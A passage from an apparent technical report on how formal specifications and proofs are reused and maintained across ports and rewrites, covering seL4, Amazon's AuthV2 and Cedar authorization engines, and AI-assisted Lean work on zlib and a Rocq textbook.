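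He wrote that the 32-bit Arm proof had involved a lot of learning, that the x86-64 work had since removed the difficulties of 64-bit processors, and that the proofs had become somewhat more abstract about the architecture. Only the greater abstraction clearly means reusing the old proof, because a team that has learned how to verify a kernel will be faster at the next one even if it discards the old proof. Klein and colleagues expected that, with their experience and finished tools, verifying an entirely new kernel by the same method would take 6 person-years. A port would have to take clearly less effort than that, which is only a forecast, to be evidence of reuse.

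Heiser also saw reasons why 64-bit Arm could take a lot of work. It seemed a bit more complex, and the parts of the processor that only a kernel uses were different enough to make it essentially a new port, much like RISC-V. Proofcraft did the work. In the comments under *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), a post on his blog microkerneldude, Heiser estimated that the remaining work would take a few person-years of highly specialized time, and said that the project was not fully funded. Because the estimate leaves out work already done, it does not show whether the whole port took less than 6 person-years.

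A port that takes a few person-years is far too expensive if the alternative is reading the code. At 200 lines an hour, reviewers would finish 8,700 lines in about 44 hours, and a person-year is around 1,700 hours. The port compares much better for an owner who would otherwise pay for high-assurance certification. Klein and colleagues give an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. Their own kernel and proof cost $362 per line, and they estimated that doing the same with a new kernel would cost $127 per line.

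That saving depends on regulators accepting the proof in place of other evidence. June Andronick, who runs Proofcraft, told the seL4 Summit (2026) that the draft European security standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification until she proposed it. Under that draft, a verified kernel would have needed extra work to produce weaker evidence, such as a source-code analysis scan. The drafters have accepted her three additions but have not finished the standard.

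### Separating shared proofs from architecture-specific ones

The quickest way to port a large proof is to copy it and edit the copy until the proof assistant accepts it. Much of seL4's proof was ported this way for a while, but every later change to the kernel then has to go into each copy. The maintainers' alternative, the architecture split, aims to prove as much as possible once, without referring to the details of any processor (seL4, *Architecture Split*).

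Each proof file that mixes general and processor-specific material is split into two files, or sometimes three. A setting determines which architecture's files Isabelle loads, so the general files can load their processor-specific counterparts without naming a processor. Arm-specific material also goes into an Arm namespace, so that a general proof cannot use an Arm definition by accident.

One small lemma in the document shows how this works. When the kernel clears memory, it calls a processor-specific function, and the general proofs rely on this function having no effect on the modelled state. The old proof used the Arm definition to show this. Now the general file states it as an assumption and proves its lemmas from that. The Arm file then proves the assumption from the Arm definition, and Isabelle makes the general lemmas available for Arm. Supporting a new architecture requires proving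 the same assumption for its own function.

Together, these assumptions specify what the kernel needs from a processor, and a port has to satisfy them. They let the next port reuse the general proofs unedited, instead of copying and adapting them.

The split has progressed slowly. *Architecture Split* explains that only the abstract specification and its invariants were really divided, while the other proofs remained duplicated between architectures. In 2009, about 75 of the 150-odd invariants concerned the abstract specification, so the division covered at most about half of them. The duplicated proofs contain markers where someone still has to separate the two kinds of material. A commit by Rafal Kolanski of Proofcraft in the seL4 proof repository shows that the work had reached the refinement proofs by July 2025.

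Virtual memory is the hardest part to share across architectures. The processor translates a program's addresses into physical ones by looking them up in page tables, which the kernel must build in the exact layout the hardware expects. Heiser wrote that a lot of the verification effort goes into this part. He expected IBM's Power architecture to need significantly more work than the others because its page tables are quite different, while those of the existing architectures are at least superficially similar. Nobody had asked for a Power port, so this expectation was not tested. The effects also extend beyond the code that handles page tables. One invariant requires every address space to contain the kernel's own code and data, so every operation that changes an address space must preserve this invariant.

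The security proofs also raised processor-specific difficulties. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft reported at the seL4 Summit that the company had recently extended them to 64-bit Arm. The proofs now had to cover floating-point units and the virtual processors used by guest operating systems. The contents of both can stay in physical registers after the kernel switches to another program, and the team needed new proof techniques to handle them.

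The abstract specification includes architecture-specific files, which define, among other things, some of the operations that programs can ask the kernel to perform. seL4 therefore has one shared specification for most of its behavior and a separate specification for each of the four architectures for the rest. Porting the kernel to a new architecture requires people to write and audit additional specification text, and the opening section's arithmetic did not include that work.

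### What a change to the kernel costs

Klein and colleagues could not give a general estimate of the effort re-verification takes, but they recorded how much effort particular changes had required. The kind of change affected the effort far more than its size did.

| Change | Effect on the specification | Work to make the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local optimizations | none | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
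| Fast path for messages | abstract specification unchanged | not given | 5 person-months |
| A system call that batches existing calls | small addition | 1 day | under a week |
| Interrupts, Arm page tables and address spaces | large addition | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | changes existing rules | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

The two optimizations are behavior-preserving rewrites. The fast path is a streamlined route through the C code for the most common kind of message. The 5 person-months spent on it include extending the proof framework, which later work can use. Small optimizations took two to three times as long to verify as to write. In one case the proof saved work, because a known invariant let the team reduce a patch of about 20 lines to one line.

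Reply capabilities show how much proof work a change in behavior can require. A reply capability is a single-use token that a program receives so that it can answer a message. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities in only a few carefully controlled places, and many invariants relied on that. With reply capabilities, it also did so during ordinary message passing. Some conditions that the old proofs needed were false on the new paths, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. The repair took 17% of the original proof effort, although the change affected less than 5% of the code.

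This reverses the earlier result that a behavior change saves time whenever at least two versions are live. In seL4, repairing the proof takes much longer than reading the changed code, so each additional live version makes a change take longer unless the versions share the proof. The architecture split therefore matters more for later changes than for the ports themselves.

Klein and colleagues point out that once the kernel is verified, nobody has to change it to fix implementation bugs, since the code can no longer depart from its specification. Testing and student projects found 16 bugs in the C code, and verification found another 144.

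The designers also reduced the number of behavior changes from the start by having seL4 provide mechanisms, such as message passing and access control, and letting system builders decide who may communicate with whom. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that they made the kernel general so that people could configure it for many uses without verifying it again. In their example, an autonomous Boeing helicopter, seL4 kept untrusted Linux software away from the flight-critical parts, and attackers with full control of the Linux system could not break out of it. This spreads the effort of the proof over many systems that run the same kernel, without further implementations.

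### Maintenance since 2009

After the first proof, the team had Isabelle check all the proofs after every commit, and kept new kernel work on an experimental branch until the verification team had agreed to verify it. The proofs grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to around 500,000 in 2015, as the kernel gained features and the team proved more properties.

The effort of verification has affected which rewrites people consider worthwhile. In 2014 the verified fast path needed 227 processor cycles to deliver a message, and the best unverified version needed 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version. The team did not adopt it because the best code depended on the processor generation and kept changing, and further re-verification brought diminishing gains.

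Real-time scheduling has taken longer still. In 2017, *Provably Trustworthy Systems* already listed it as a recent addition to the kernel. In 2026, seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists proofs of the executable specification for the real-time version on 32-bit Arm and RISC-V, with the proofs of the C code still in progress. Lack of money explains some of the delay, since Heiser mentioned that this work was not fully funded either, so the nine years since 2017 were not all spent working on it.

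A small feature for one architecture can also affect the proofs for another. In July 2025 the developers added a capability for sending a type of interrupt on Arm. The most recent commits to five proof directories, all dated 7 July, concern this feature, and one of them updates the confidentiality proof for RISC-V.

### Proofs for one board at a time

The seL4 proofs apply only to particular configurations of the kernel. Klein (2023), in *Reducing the reliance on verification experts for seL4 proofs*, counted 32 hardware platforms that seL4 supported, of which 6 supported verification. The specification contained fixed values, such as the memory regions of a particular board, so a board with different values needed an updated proof.

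Such an update is usually easy and takes an expert a few days to a few weeks. But each board then has its own branch of the proofs to maintain. One proof check runs for more than six hours, and when a change breaks something, someone has to repair every branch. Klein describes this maintenance as boring and expensive.

Klein proposed replacing the fixed values with conditions, for example that a memory region starts at an address with a certain alignment and lies above some limit. The team would prove once that the kernel is correct for all values that meet the conditions. For a new board, the build system would then check the values, and nobody would need to change the proof. He thought this was achievable for a large set of boards, but was more cautious about optional hardware such as a floating-point unit, where the kernel's code itself differs.

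*Verified Configurations* lists seven configurations with a finished proof that the C code is correct, but the further guarantees vary a good deal:

| Architecture | Configurations with verified C code | Most complete set of proofs listed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | 4 | correctness with fast path, integrity, confidentiality, compiled binary, start-up of user programs |
| x86-64 | 1 | correctness without the fast path |
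| RISC-V | 1 | correctness, integrity, confidentiality; fast path in progress |
| 64-bit Arm | 1 | correctness with fast path; integrity in progress |

The entry for 64-bit Arm appears to lag behind Barry's report. Heiser also announced on his blog in 2021 that the RISC-V proof reached the compiled binary. In that step, automatic provers compare the binary with the C code, one short sequence at a time. The team had already built the tools for 32-bit Arm but had to adapt them to 64-bit values, which enormously enlarge the space of possible states. The analysis of the kernel's worst-case running time did not carry over directly either, and Heiser's group was still re-establishing it for the RISC-V real-time kernel in 2026.

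None of the configurations covers the start-up code or the hardware that controls devices' access to memory. A company that runs seL4 on an unlisted board, or turns on an unlisted option, is running code that is closely related to verified code but has not itself been proved correct.

### AI-written proofs for seL4

Language models have become much better at proving seL4's theorems. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) trains models on pairs of proof states and next steps. Conventional tools try to repair steps that Isabelle rejects, and to finish the remaining goals when the search stalls. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4, substantially more than Sledgehammer, Isabelle's own automatic prover, or earlier systems based on language models. Another 2026 system proved 51.67% of a different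 set of 660 seL4 theorems, compared with 27.06% for previous attempts.

These rates do not directly measure how much work a port would take. The theorems came from completed proofs, so people had already found the right invariants and broken the argument into lemmas. Most of the original effort went into finding invariants, and a model that can prove a given lemma may not be able to work out which lemma a new page-table layout requires. The theorems that the systems failed to prove may also require a disproportionate share of the work.

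Maintenance looks like a better fit for models. After a small change to the kernel, most theorem statements stay the same, the old proofs are nearly right, and the copies for different architectures need similar repairs. If models took over this work, people would spend less effort re-checking each live version. That re-checking is why behavior changes are so laborious at seL4.

There is no good evidence yet that a port or a change takes less effort than it used to. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds systems on seL4, argued in a keynote at the 2026 summit that AI is rapidly lowering the barrier to entry, but his abstract gives no figures. *Verified Configurations* still describes verification as more time-intensive than software development.

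Even if models could write every proof and the fixed values were generated automatically, as Klein plans, somebody would still have to check by hand that those values match the real board, usually by testing it. A proof assistant would not catch a mismatch, because it would accept a proof about a memory region that the board does not have.

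## Amazon's authorization engines: rewrites and releases checked against a specification

An authorization engine decides whether to allow a request by checking it against a set of policies, which are rules about who may do what to which resource. Amazon's engineers check two such engines against specifications. One controls access to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, and replaced an older engine in 2024. The other is part of Cedar, an open-source policy language that developers use in their own applications.

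Both are easier to specify than seL4. The effect of a kernel call depends on what the kernel has stored, but an authorization engine calculates its answer from its input alone, so anyone can compare two engines by giving them the same input.

### Writing down what the old engine did

The old AWS engine was a Java program that had been in use for about a decade. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) calls it AuthV1 and its replacement AuthV2. More than 200 AWS services together call the engine over a billion times a second. By 2019 the maintainers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a complicated change, even an optimization, would not change results for existing customers.

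The public documentation gave general rules. For example, the engine denies a request if any policy denies it, even if others allow it, or if no policy covers it. For the finer details, the team had to read the Java code. They wrote the specification as a program so that they could run it beside the old engine. The first version, 1,100 lines of Scala, took about two months. They used Scala, which can run alongside Java, because the verification language Dafny had no suitable compiler to Java at the time.

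The team ran AuthV1's existing tests on this model, then compared the two on generated inputs. Purely random inputs tested little, because a random request rarely matches a random policy and the engine denies it at once, so the team hand-wrote generators that produced matching requests and policies. After about three person-months, the tests covered 83% of the instructions and 72% of the branches, and had exposed 13 differences between the model and AuthV1.

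They then moved the specification to Dafny and proved 52 lemmas about it, including the rule that a denial overrides everything else. These proofs test whether the specification matches what customers and maintainers believe about the engine, which comparison with the old code cannot do.

Matching text against a pattern is a good example of how the specification differs from production code. A policy may apply to every file whose name fits a pattern such as `photo-*.jpg`, where `*` stands for any run of characters and `?` for any single one. In outline, the specification is:

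```
match(pattern, text):
  pattern empty            yes if text is empty, otherwise no
  pattern starts with *    match(rest of pattern, text), or
                           text not empty and match(pattern, rest of text)
  text empty               no
  first characters fit     match(rest of pattern, rest of text)
  otherwise                no
```

A reviewer can check this in a minute or two, but it tries both possibilities at each star, so its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text. The production method uses a loop whose running time grows only with the square of the length. It takes 220 lines of Dafny, half of which are only for the proof.

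### Proving the new engine, then running it beside the old one

The team first considered proving the existing Java code correct, but the available tools handled its exceptions and mutable data poorly, so they wrote a new engine in Dafny instead. The engine has roughly one fast method for each function in the specification. Each method must return the same value as its function on every input, and Dafny's automatic solver checks this.

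AWS needed Java, but Dafny's standard compiler produced Java that was slow and hard to read, so the team wrote a compiler that translates a subset of Dafny into Java almost line by line. AuthV1's operators could then review this Java without learning Dafny.

| Part of AuthV2 | Lines |
|---|---|
| First specification, in Scala | 1,100 |
| Dafny specification and proofs | 11,570 |
| Assumptions about Java's libraries | 1,557 |
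| Dafny implementation | 2,751 |
| Generated Java | 3,303 |

Chakarov and colleagues do not report the size of the Dafny specification separately from its proofs, so the Scala version is the best available guide. The Scala specification was a third as long as the generated Java, but it used a library for pattern matching, which the Dafny specification had to define. The assumptions about Java's libraries also need auditing, because Dafny accepts them without proof. They take up 1,557 lines, more than the Scala specification.

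Reviewers and stakeholders reviewed the generated Java by hand, so the specification did not save the review hours counted in the opening section's formula. Reading 3,303 lines at 200 lines an hour would take one person about 17 hours, a small part of a four-year project. The team spent about a third of its effort on the specification, proofs and implementation, another third on the compiler, and the rest on testing.

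For the final tests, AuthV2 ran as a shadow of AuthV1 during 2023, receiving the same production requests while customers got only AuthV1's answers. The team began with 0.1% of requests and increased the share to 100% as mismatches became rarer. They deployed eight versions this way. The last one agreed with AuthV1 on 10<sup>15</sup> samples, about twelve days of traffic at a billion requests a second.

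Shadow testing exposed seven mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification rather than by the proofs or tools. In one case the team had dropped milliseconds from dates and times to keep the specification simple, reasoning that policy changes take seconds to spread through a global system anyway. AuthV1 kept the milliseconds, which sometimes changed the decision. Other mismatches involved wildcards and the representation of Unicode text. Because the new engine was proved to match the specification, it had the same mistakes, and the team found them only because the old engine was still running. After the launch, the team ran AuthV1 as the shadow for a month, saw no differences, and turned it off. Since then, the Dafny specification has been the main record of what the engine must do.

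### Optimizing under a fixed specification

AuthV2's average response time was 65% shorter than AuthV1's across all services. On four busy services, response times for the slowest 1% of requests improved by 83%.

The team achieved part of this gain by reusing the specification. When the shadow runs revealed cases in which the new engine was slower than it could be, the team optimized the Dafny code, proved it against the same specification again, and deployed it in the next shadow version. They removed repeated calculations, wrote special versions of library methods for particular inputs, and avoided copying data that nothing would modify. These optimizations all rewrote parts of one program, and none caused a difference in behavior.

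Less is documented about changes after the launch. Chakarov and colleagues write that they have already made changes to AuthV2 quickly and with confidence, but they do not list or count them. To add a feature, they edit the specification, prove that the new version is backward compatible with the old one, and then prove that the code satisfies the new version. The compatibility proof is extra work that the opening arithmetic did not include, but it also replaces some of the audit, because a reviewer who trusts it needs to read only the new behavior.

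Proof maintenance was a burden here too. Chakarov and colleagues found that their proofs were brittle: a proof could fail after an unrelated edit or a new version of a tool. Most changes broke at least one proof, and deployments were delayed by up to 14 days. The team reduced the proof conditions it had flagged as brittle from 41 to 4, largely by hiding definitions from the solver until a proof explicitly revealed them. This made the proofs longer, and those in the string-processing module grew from 300 lines to 1,100. The people who work with these longer proofs may not be specialists, since *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, a talk abstract, describes a large code base in which many developers are unfamiliar with formal methods.

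Amazon's researchers have also modeled the engine to analyze policies. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) formalizes how the engine's several types of policy interact and uses the result in an analysis tool. The tool helps people who write policies, but the work does not add another implementation.

### Cedar's model and its daily tests

A Cedar policy begins with `permit` or `forbid`. The engine allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. Cedar's validator checks policies against a schema, which lists the types of user, action and resource in an application. The validator should reject any policy that could cause a type error when the engine runs it.

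Amazon's team wrote a reference model of Cedar's engine and validator in Lean and proved properties of that model (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). They wrote the production code separately in Rust and test it against the model, but have not proved the two equivalent.

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Production Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | – |
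| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | – | – | 4,114 |
| Total lines | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

According to Lean's website, the model is about a tenth of the size of the production code. But the Rust total includes the parser, which turns policy text into a data structure and has no Lean model. Without the parser, the Rust code is seven times as long as the model, which is still far above the size floor. Disselkoen and colleagues attribute the difference to optimizations, code that gives users helpful diagnostics, and features that the model omits. Optimizing for speed probably explains less of the difference than one would expect, because the Lean authorizer had a median time of 6 microseconds in tests, compared with 10 for the Rust one.

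The testing loop works as follows:

1. A generator creates a random schema, then a set of users, resources and groups that fit it.
2. It creates policies and requests that refer to those same users and resources, because independently generated ones would mostly trigger errors.
3. The harness sends each input to the Lean model and the Rust code and compares the outputs.
4. If they differ, a developer works out which one is wrong and fixes it.
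5. The testing tool favors inputs that reach code it has not yet run, and saves a small set of useful ones. These become ordinary tests that run whenever a developer changes the code.

The team runs each test target for six hours a day, which is usually enough for millions of inputs. They found that running every line of code was a poor measure of thoroughness. In a typical run, 35.5% of the generated conditions were just `true` or `false`, so they added a generator of more varied expressions, which cut the share to 9.7%.

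Testing the Rust code instead of proving it correct makes it easier to change, because a developer who optimizes the evaluator has no proof to repair. Disselkoen and colleagues considered compiling the Lean model into production code, but judged in 2024 that few developers knew Lean and that the generated C would be hard to debug. They also judged the tools for proving Rust code correct too limited at the time.

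### What the proofs and tests found

Proofs about the model uncovered four bugs in the validator. One made it run forever on certain inputs, and random testing had missed it because such inputs are extremely unlikely.

Testing found 21 more, but only 10 of these came from comparing Rust with Lean. The other 11 came from tests of the Rust code alone, such as printing a policy, parsing the text and checking that the result matches the original. A project without a formal specification could have found those 11 too.

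Of the 10 disagreements with the model, Disselkoen and colleagues describe two as errors in the Rust code and one as an error in the model. In the other seven, the two programs did different things. For example, one accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the other did not. The most instructive disagreement was about the length of a string, which the two programs measured in different units. The same ambiguity was hidden in the leftpad proofs in the opening section. Here, running the two implementations side by side revealed it, and the team dropped the feature because they thought it would confuse users.

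Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed. Three involved malformed policies or schemas, which the generators did not produce, and three were in code that the comparison never called. Two were in the Rust evaluator, including a mistake in the `in` operation, which determines whether a user belongs to a group. Many policies depend on that operation, and a proof like AuthV2's would have covered it.

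### Releases that kept the language

The Rust package and the Cedar language have separate version numbers, which makes it possible to distinguish changes to the code from changes to what the code must do. The version table that Cedar publishes lists 13 language versions between May 2023 and June 2025. The five most recent show how the two numbers relate:

| Language version | Date | Main changes | Rust package versions |
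|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | September 2024 | removal of unspecified entities, stricter naming rules | 4.0.0–4.1.1 |
| 4.1 | October 2024 | tags on entities | 4.2.0–4.2.3 |
| 4.2 | January 2025 | new operators, experimental dates and times | 4.3.0–4.3.4 |
| 4.3 | April 2025 | dates and times, enumerated types | 4.4.0–4.4.2 |
| 4.4 | June 2025 | trailing commas in policies | 4.5.0–4.8.2 |

If the developers skipped no version numbers, the Rust package had 20 major or minor releases from 2.0 to 4.8. Eleven introduced a language version and nine did not. The case for reuse is stronger among patch releases. Seven language versions each cover a single run of patch numbers. Those runs contain 27 releases, again if no numbers were skipped, and 20 of them did not change the language.

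Changing the language does not always require changing the model either. Four of the twelve versions after the first change only how people write policies or schemas: whitespace in names, a new schema format, a file format for policy sets, and trailing commas. The model has no parser, so, judging from the version descriptions, at most eight of the twelve should have required edits to it. One of those eight backported a new multiplication operator to an older version.

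Still, a new language version every two months or so is fast, given how much work one addition can involve. The `is` operator, which tests the type of a user or resource, took almost five months from the first draft of its proposal to merged code. The proposal, in Cedar's collection of accepted changes, listed updates to the parser, evaluator, validator, formal model, proofs and test framework. With a single Rust implementation, the formal model added work to this change, as expected from the opening arithmetic for one live version.

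The releases that left the language unchanged are also modest examples of amortization. They contain bug fixes, improvements for developers and changes to the Rust interface, and none is known to be a complete rewrite. The opening formula has no term for such small edits. Each edit saves time only if the automatic comparison replaces some human review, and Disselkoen and colleagues do not claim that it did. They report more confidence in the code, but not saved hours.

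The only complete rewrite that the team documented was of the specification's model and proofs, and it left the Rust code unchanged. Following an October 2023 proposal (Cedar, 2023), the team moved the model and proofs from Dafny to Lean, which was better suited to large proofs about the validator, and retired the Dafny version in March 2024. They therefore wrote part of the specification twice, whereas the opening arithmetic counted S only once.

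By August 2026 Cedar's guide described language version 4.5, and the Cedar package for Rust had already reached 4.11.1.

### A second implementation and several live versions

Cedar now has a second engine, written in Go, which it lists alongside the Rust engine. Its Java project only provides bindings that let Java programs call the Rust code. The 2024 notes in Cedar's *Releases* for the Go version mention nightly tests on a saved corpus of inputs, which serves as a conformance suite. This is reuse across languages, but a weaker kind, because the corpus is fixed and the random daily comparison with the Lean model that Disselkoen and colleagues describe covers only the Rust code.

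The Lean model does not describe how the bindings pass data from Java to Rust, and a vulnerability arose there. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55772*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, an attacker who controlled certain keys in a Java program's data could make the Rust evaluator treat an ordinary record as a reference to a user or resource. The evaluator may have handled what it received exactly as the model requires. The developers had to fix three release lines of the bindings.

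Older versions of the language also stay in use. The Cedar team added the general multiplication operator to version 2 three days after adding it to version 3, so at least two versions were live and each had to match its specification. Amazon Verified Permissions, a service that runs Cedar for customers, lags behind the open-source project. AWS's *Amazon Verified Permissions now supports Cedar 4.5* (2025), whose title uses the Rust package's version number, announced support for the `is` operator 20 months after the operator was first released.

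### Fixed behavior, faster code

Authorization suits a long-lived specification because customers' policies depend on the engine's exact behavior, and a small change can give the wrong person access. In 2023, a typo in a demonstration revealed that Cedar accepted spaces and comments inside the names of users and resources. An application had tried to block certain inputs by looking for a particular piece of text, and an extra space let a caller past the check. The Cedar developers banned the spaces where programs pass names as strings, but still allowed them inside policies. Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error, so a ban there might have disabled a customer's `forbid` rule that contained a stray space and let requests through.

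Cedar's developers generally avoid changes that break existing policies, but they have made several. AWS warns that some customers' policy stores could not move from Cedar 2 to Cedar 4, partly because a stricter validator rejects more policies and built-in functions behave differently. The AWS engine could not change in this way because it was already deciding requests for hundreds of services when the team began. Any difference counted as a defect, including differences of milliseconds in response time.

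Every request has to wait for a decision, so there is always a reason to make the code faster. Before the engine had a specification, AWS also put each change through code review, security review and outside penetration tests, so the hours R and D in the opening formula were real for this engine. A specification might eventually replace some of those hours, but so far AuthV2 has had the proof in addition to the reviews.

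People wrote both engines by hand, according to Chakarov and colleagues, so neither is evidence about AI systems rewriting code under a specification. AI has instead been used to write the policies that such engines evaluate. *AutoCedar* (2026) turns reviewed requirements into a fixed formal target, then has a language model write a Cedar policy to meet it. Cedar's validator checks each attempt, and a tool that translates policies into logic searches for requests on which the policy does not meet the target. The model then repairs the policy. On 200 cases with a reference policy, the result was equivalent to the reference in 89% of cases, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

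## Using the existing program as the specification: zlib and a Rocq textbook in Lean

Amazon's models of its authorization engines are much shorter than the production code. At the other extreme, the specification is a complete program that does everything the new code must do, so the reader has no less to read. Anyone porting or speeding up old software already has such a program and may not need to write any other specification. AI agents worked from existing programs in two projects in early 2026, one on the compression library zlib and the other on a Rocq textbook.

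### Translating zlib into Lean

zlib is a C library that countless systems use to compress data. Its format, DEFLATE, also appears in ZIP archives, PNG images and web traffic. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude agents translate the library into Lean in a project named lean-zip. According to de Moura, the plan had four steps. The agents wrote a clean, readable Lean version, and then ran zlib's existing tests on it. Next, they stated properties of the Lean program as theorems and proved them. Finally, they were to write an optimized version and prove it equivalent to the readable one.

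The main theorem is that compressing data with the Lean compressor and then decompressing it with the Lean decompressor returns exactly the original data. It holds for every compression level and every input shorter than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes).

In The Peterman Post's interview *Creator of Lean*, de Moura says that Morrison had this proof after a week. *Why Lean?* (2026), outside notes on the project that an AI system helped compile, counts about 660 agent sessions between 19 February and 22 April. Writing the decompressor took 4 sessions, proving it correct took 25, and the compressor and round-trip proofs took about 80 more. Some of the remaining sessions went into maintenance, including 30 sets of changes to remove about 129 uses of a proof command that tends to break when Lean's library changes. Morrison decided what to prove and diagnosed the deeper failures, but neither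 account gives her hours, so the project provides no figure for the human checking term in the opening formula.

The two accounts disagree about the reason for the one-gibibyte limit. De Moura attributes it to the way the AI system built the proof, and expected such limits to disappear. *Why Lean?* treats it as deliberate protection against zip bombs, small files that expand enormously. Slides from Lean's developers show a newer theorem, from June 2026, in which the caller chooses the maximum output size and the guarantee covers any data up to that size. This small behavior change gave the decompressor a new input, so the theorem had to change too.

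### What a round-trip theorem leaves open

The round-trip theorem relates a compressor only to its own decompressor. A compressor and decompressor that both copy their input satisfy it, although they compress nothing. The agents could also have invented a file format that no other program could open and proved the same theorem about it.

The round-trip theorem would be too weak even if the agents kept to DEFLATE. The format allows many compressed forms of the same data (Senjak 2018), and compressors such as Google's Zopfli make different tradeoffs among them. A useful decompressor has to read every valid form, but the theorem constrains lean-zip's decompressor only on the forms that lean-zip's own compressor produces. A decompressor that rejected every file from Zopfli could still satisfy the theorem.

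A reference decompressor fills this gap by determining whether any given sequence of bytes is a valid file and, if so, what data it contains. An optimized decompressor must give the same result on every input. A compressor has more freedom because it may produce any output that the reference decompressor turns back into the original data.

The reference decompressor needs separate evidence that it is correct, since no proof can connect it to the English text of the DEFLATE standard. Senjak wrote a formal specification of DEFLATE in Rocq (then called Coq) and tested it on a standard collection of files for the same reason. The evidence for lean-zip is that it passes zlib's tests. De Moura writes that this confirms lean-zip and zlib behave the same way, which is too strong given his own warning about overfitting to tests.

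The other way to check a reference decompressor is to read it. Project Nayuki's educational *Simple DEFLATE decompressor* handles the format in under 1,000 lines of commented code. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour could compare it with the standard in about five hours.

### Faults outside the proofs

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had a Claude agent attack lean-zip in April 2026. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up if it learned that the code was verified. The agent used fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the library more than 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the application code but found two faults elsewhere.

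One fault was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about this code. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the archive's size. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first, so running both programs on such an archive would also have revealed the fault.

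The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To allocate an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If a program requests 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program can write far past the end of them. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this fault, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

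The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct, so a shared runtime has the same weakness as a shared specification. But the attack was mainly a search for crashes and memory errors, so it provides little evidence that lean-zip reads the DEFLATE format correctly.

### Replacing the readable version with a fast one

A program written for clarity is usually slow. Nayuki also published a faster Java decompressor, but its code is more complicated and less modular. In a benchmark, the simple version took 74 seconds, the faster one 18 seconds, and zlib 11 seconds. An owner who wants a readable reference decompressor will probably need a second implementation for everyday use.

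lean-zip already has at least one proof of the kind that such a replacement requires. In the simple description, compressed data is a list of bits, and reading a bit removes the first one. The working code instead keeps the data as an array of bytes, along with a byte position and an offset within that byte. As *Why Lean?* describes, the agents proved that the two stay in step after every read, so that the position and offset always correspond to the bits left in the list. The seL4 proofs use the same method, on a much larger scale.

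The optimized version as a whole appears to be unfinished. De Moura called it ongoing in February 2026. In the Peterman Post interview, published later, he said Morrison was now asking the AI system to optimize the code without breaking the proofs. The June slides list the translation, the tests and the proof of correctness, but no optimized version. Using one program to check a succession of faster ones is therefore still mostly a plan for lean-zip.

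The two descriptions of the plan also set different standards. An optimizer that only has to preserve the round-trip theorem could change the file format, as long as it changed the compressor and decompressor together, but one that has to prove the new decompressor equivalent to the old one could not.

Others have tried the same step, with mixed results. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer describes writing a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format. Part of it builds a decoding table from a list of symbol probabilities. The standard gives three sample tables, and a test can compare the program's output with them. Language models went further and proved four facts about every table the function can build:

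- The table has the correct size.
- Each symbol has the correct number of entries for its probability.
- Every entry leads to a valid next position in the table.
- For each symbol that occurs, exactly one entry leads to any given next position.

An optimized decoding loop relies on these facts without checking them. The models took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, although they first had to rewrite the function in a style that is easier to reason about.

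The decompressor was ten times slower than the standard command-line tool. To speed it up, the programmer tried having language models write optimized assembly code and prove that it matched the Lean functions. This worked for tiny functions, but neither the programmer nor several models could make it work for anything larger.

Using one program as the specification for several others has worked for an Ethereum contract, though the contract is tiny compared with zlib. Ethereum users pay for each step that a contract runs, so optimizing a contract saves them money. *Provably safe EVM optimizations that compilers won't do* describes several optimized versions of one contract, each with a Lean proof that it is equivalent to the original. The original had a proof of solvency, meaning roughly that the contract can always pay what it owes, and the equivalence proofs carried this property over to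 every optimized version. The author found that proving two versions equivalent is usually much easier than proving the properties again.

### A generator that writes the specifications

lean-zip's link to the original C code consists only of tests. A company called Theorem Labs went further and made an existing program the formal standard for its translation. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a February 2026 report on its own work, the company describes how AI agents translated *Logical Foundations* from Rocq into Lean. The book teaches functional programming and formal reasoning about programs, and its definitions and theorems are Rocq code. The agents translated the definitions and the statements of the theorems, but not the proofs.

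The company built a specification generator, a program that reads a source definition and produces the theorem that any correct translation of it must satisfy, so nobody wrote a specification for each translation. People need to audit the generator only once, however many definitions it handles.

One of the company's examples is a function that takes a true-or-false value and two other values, and returns one of the two. In simplified form, its theorem is:

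```
source     if_then_else b x y  =  x when b is true, y when b is false

theorem    if b matches b', x matches x', and y matches y'
           then if_then_else b x y matches if_then_else' b' x' y'
```

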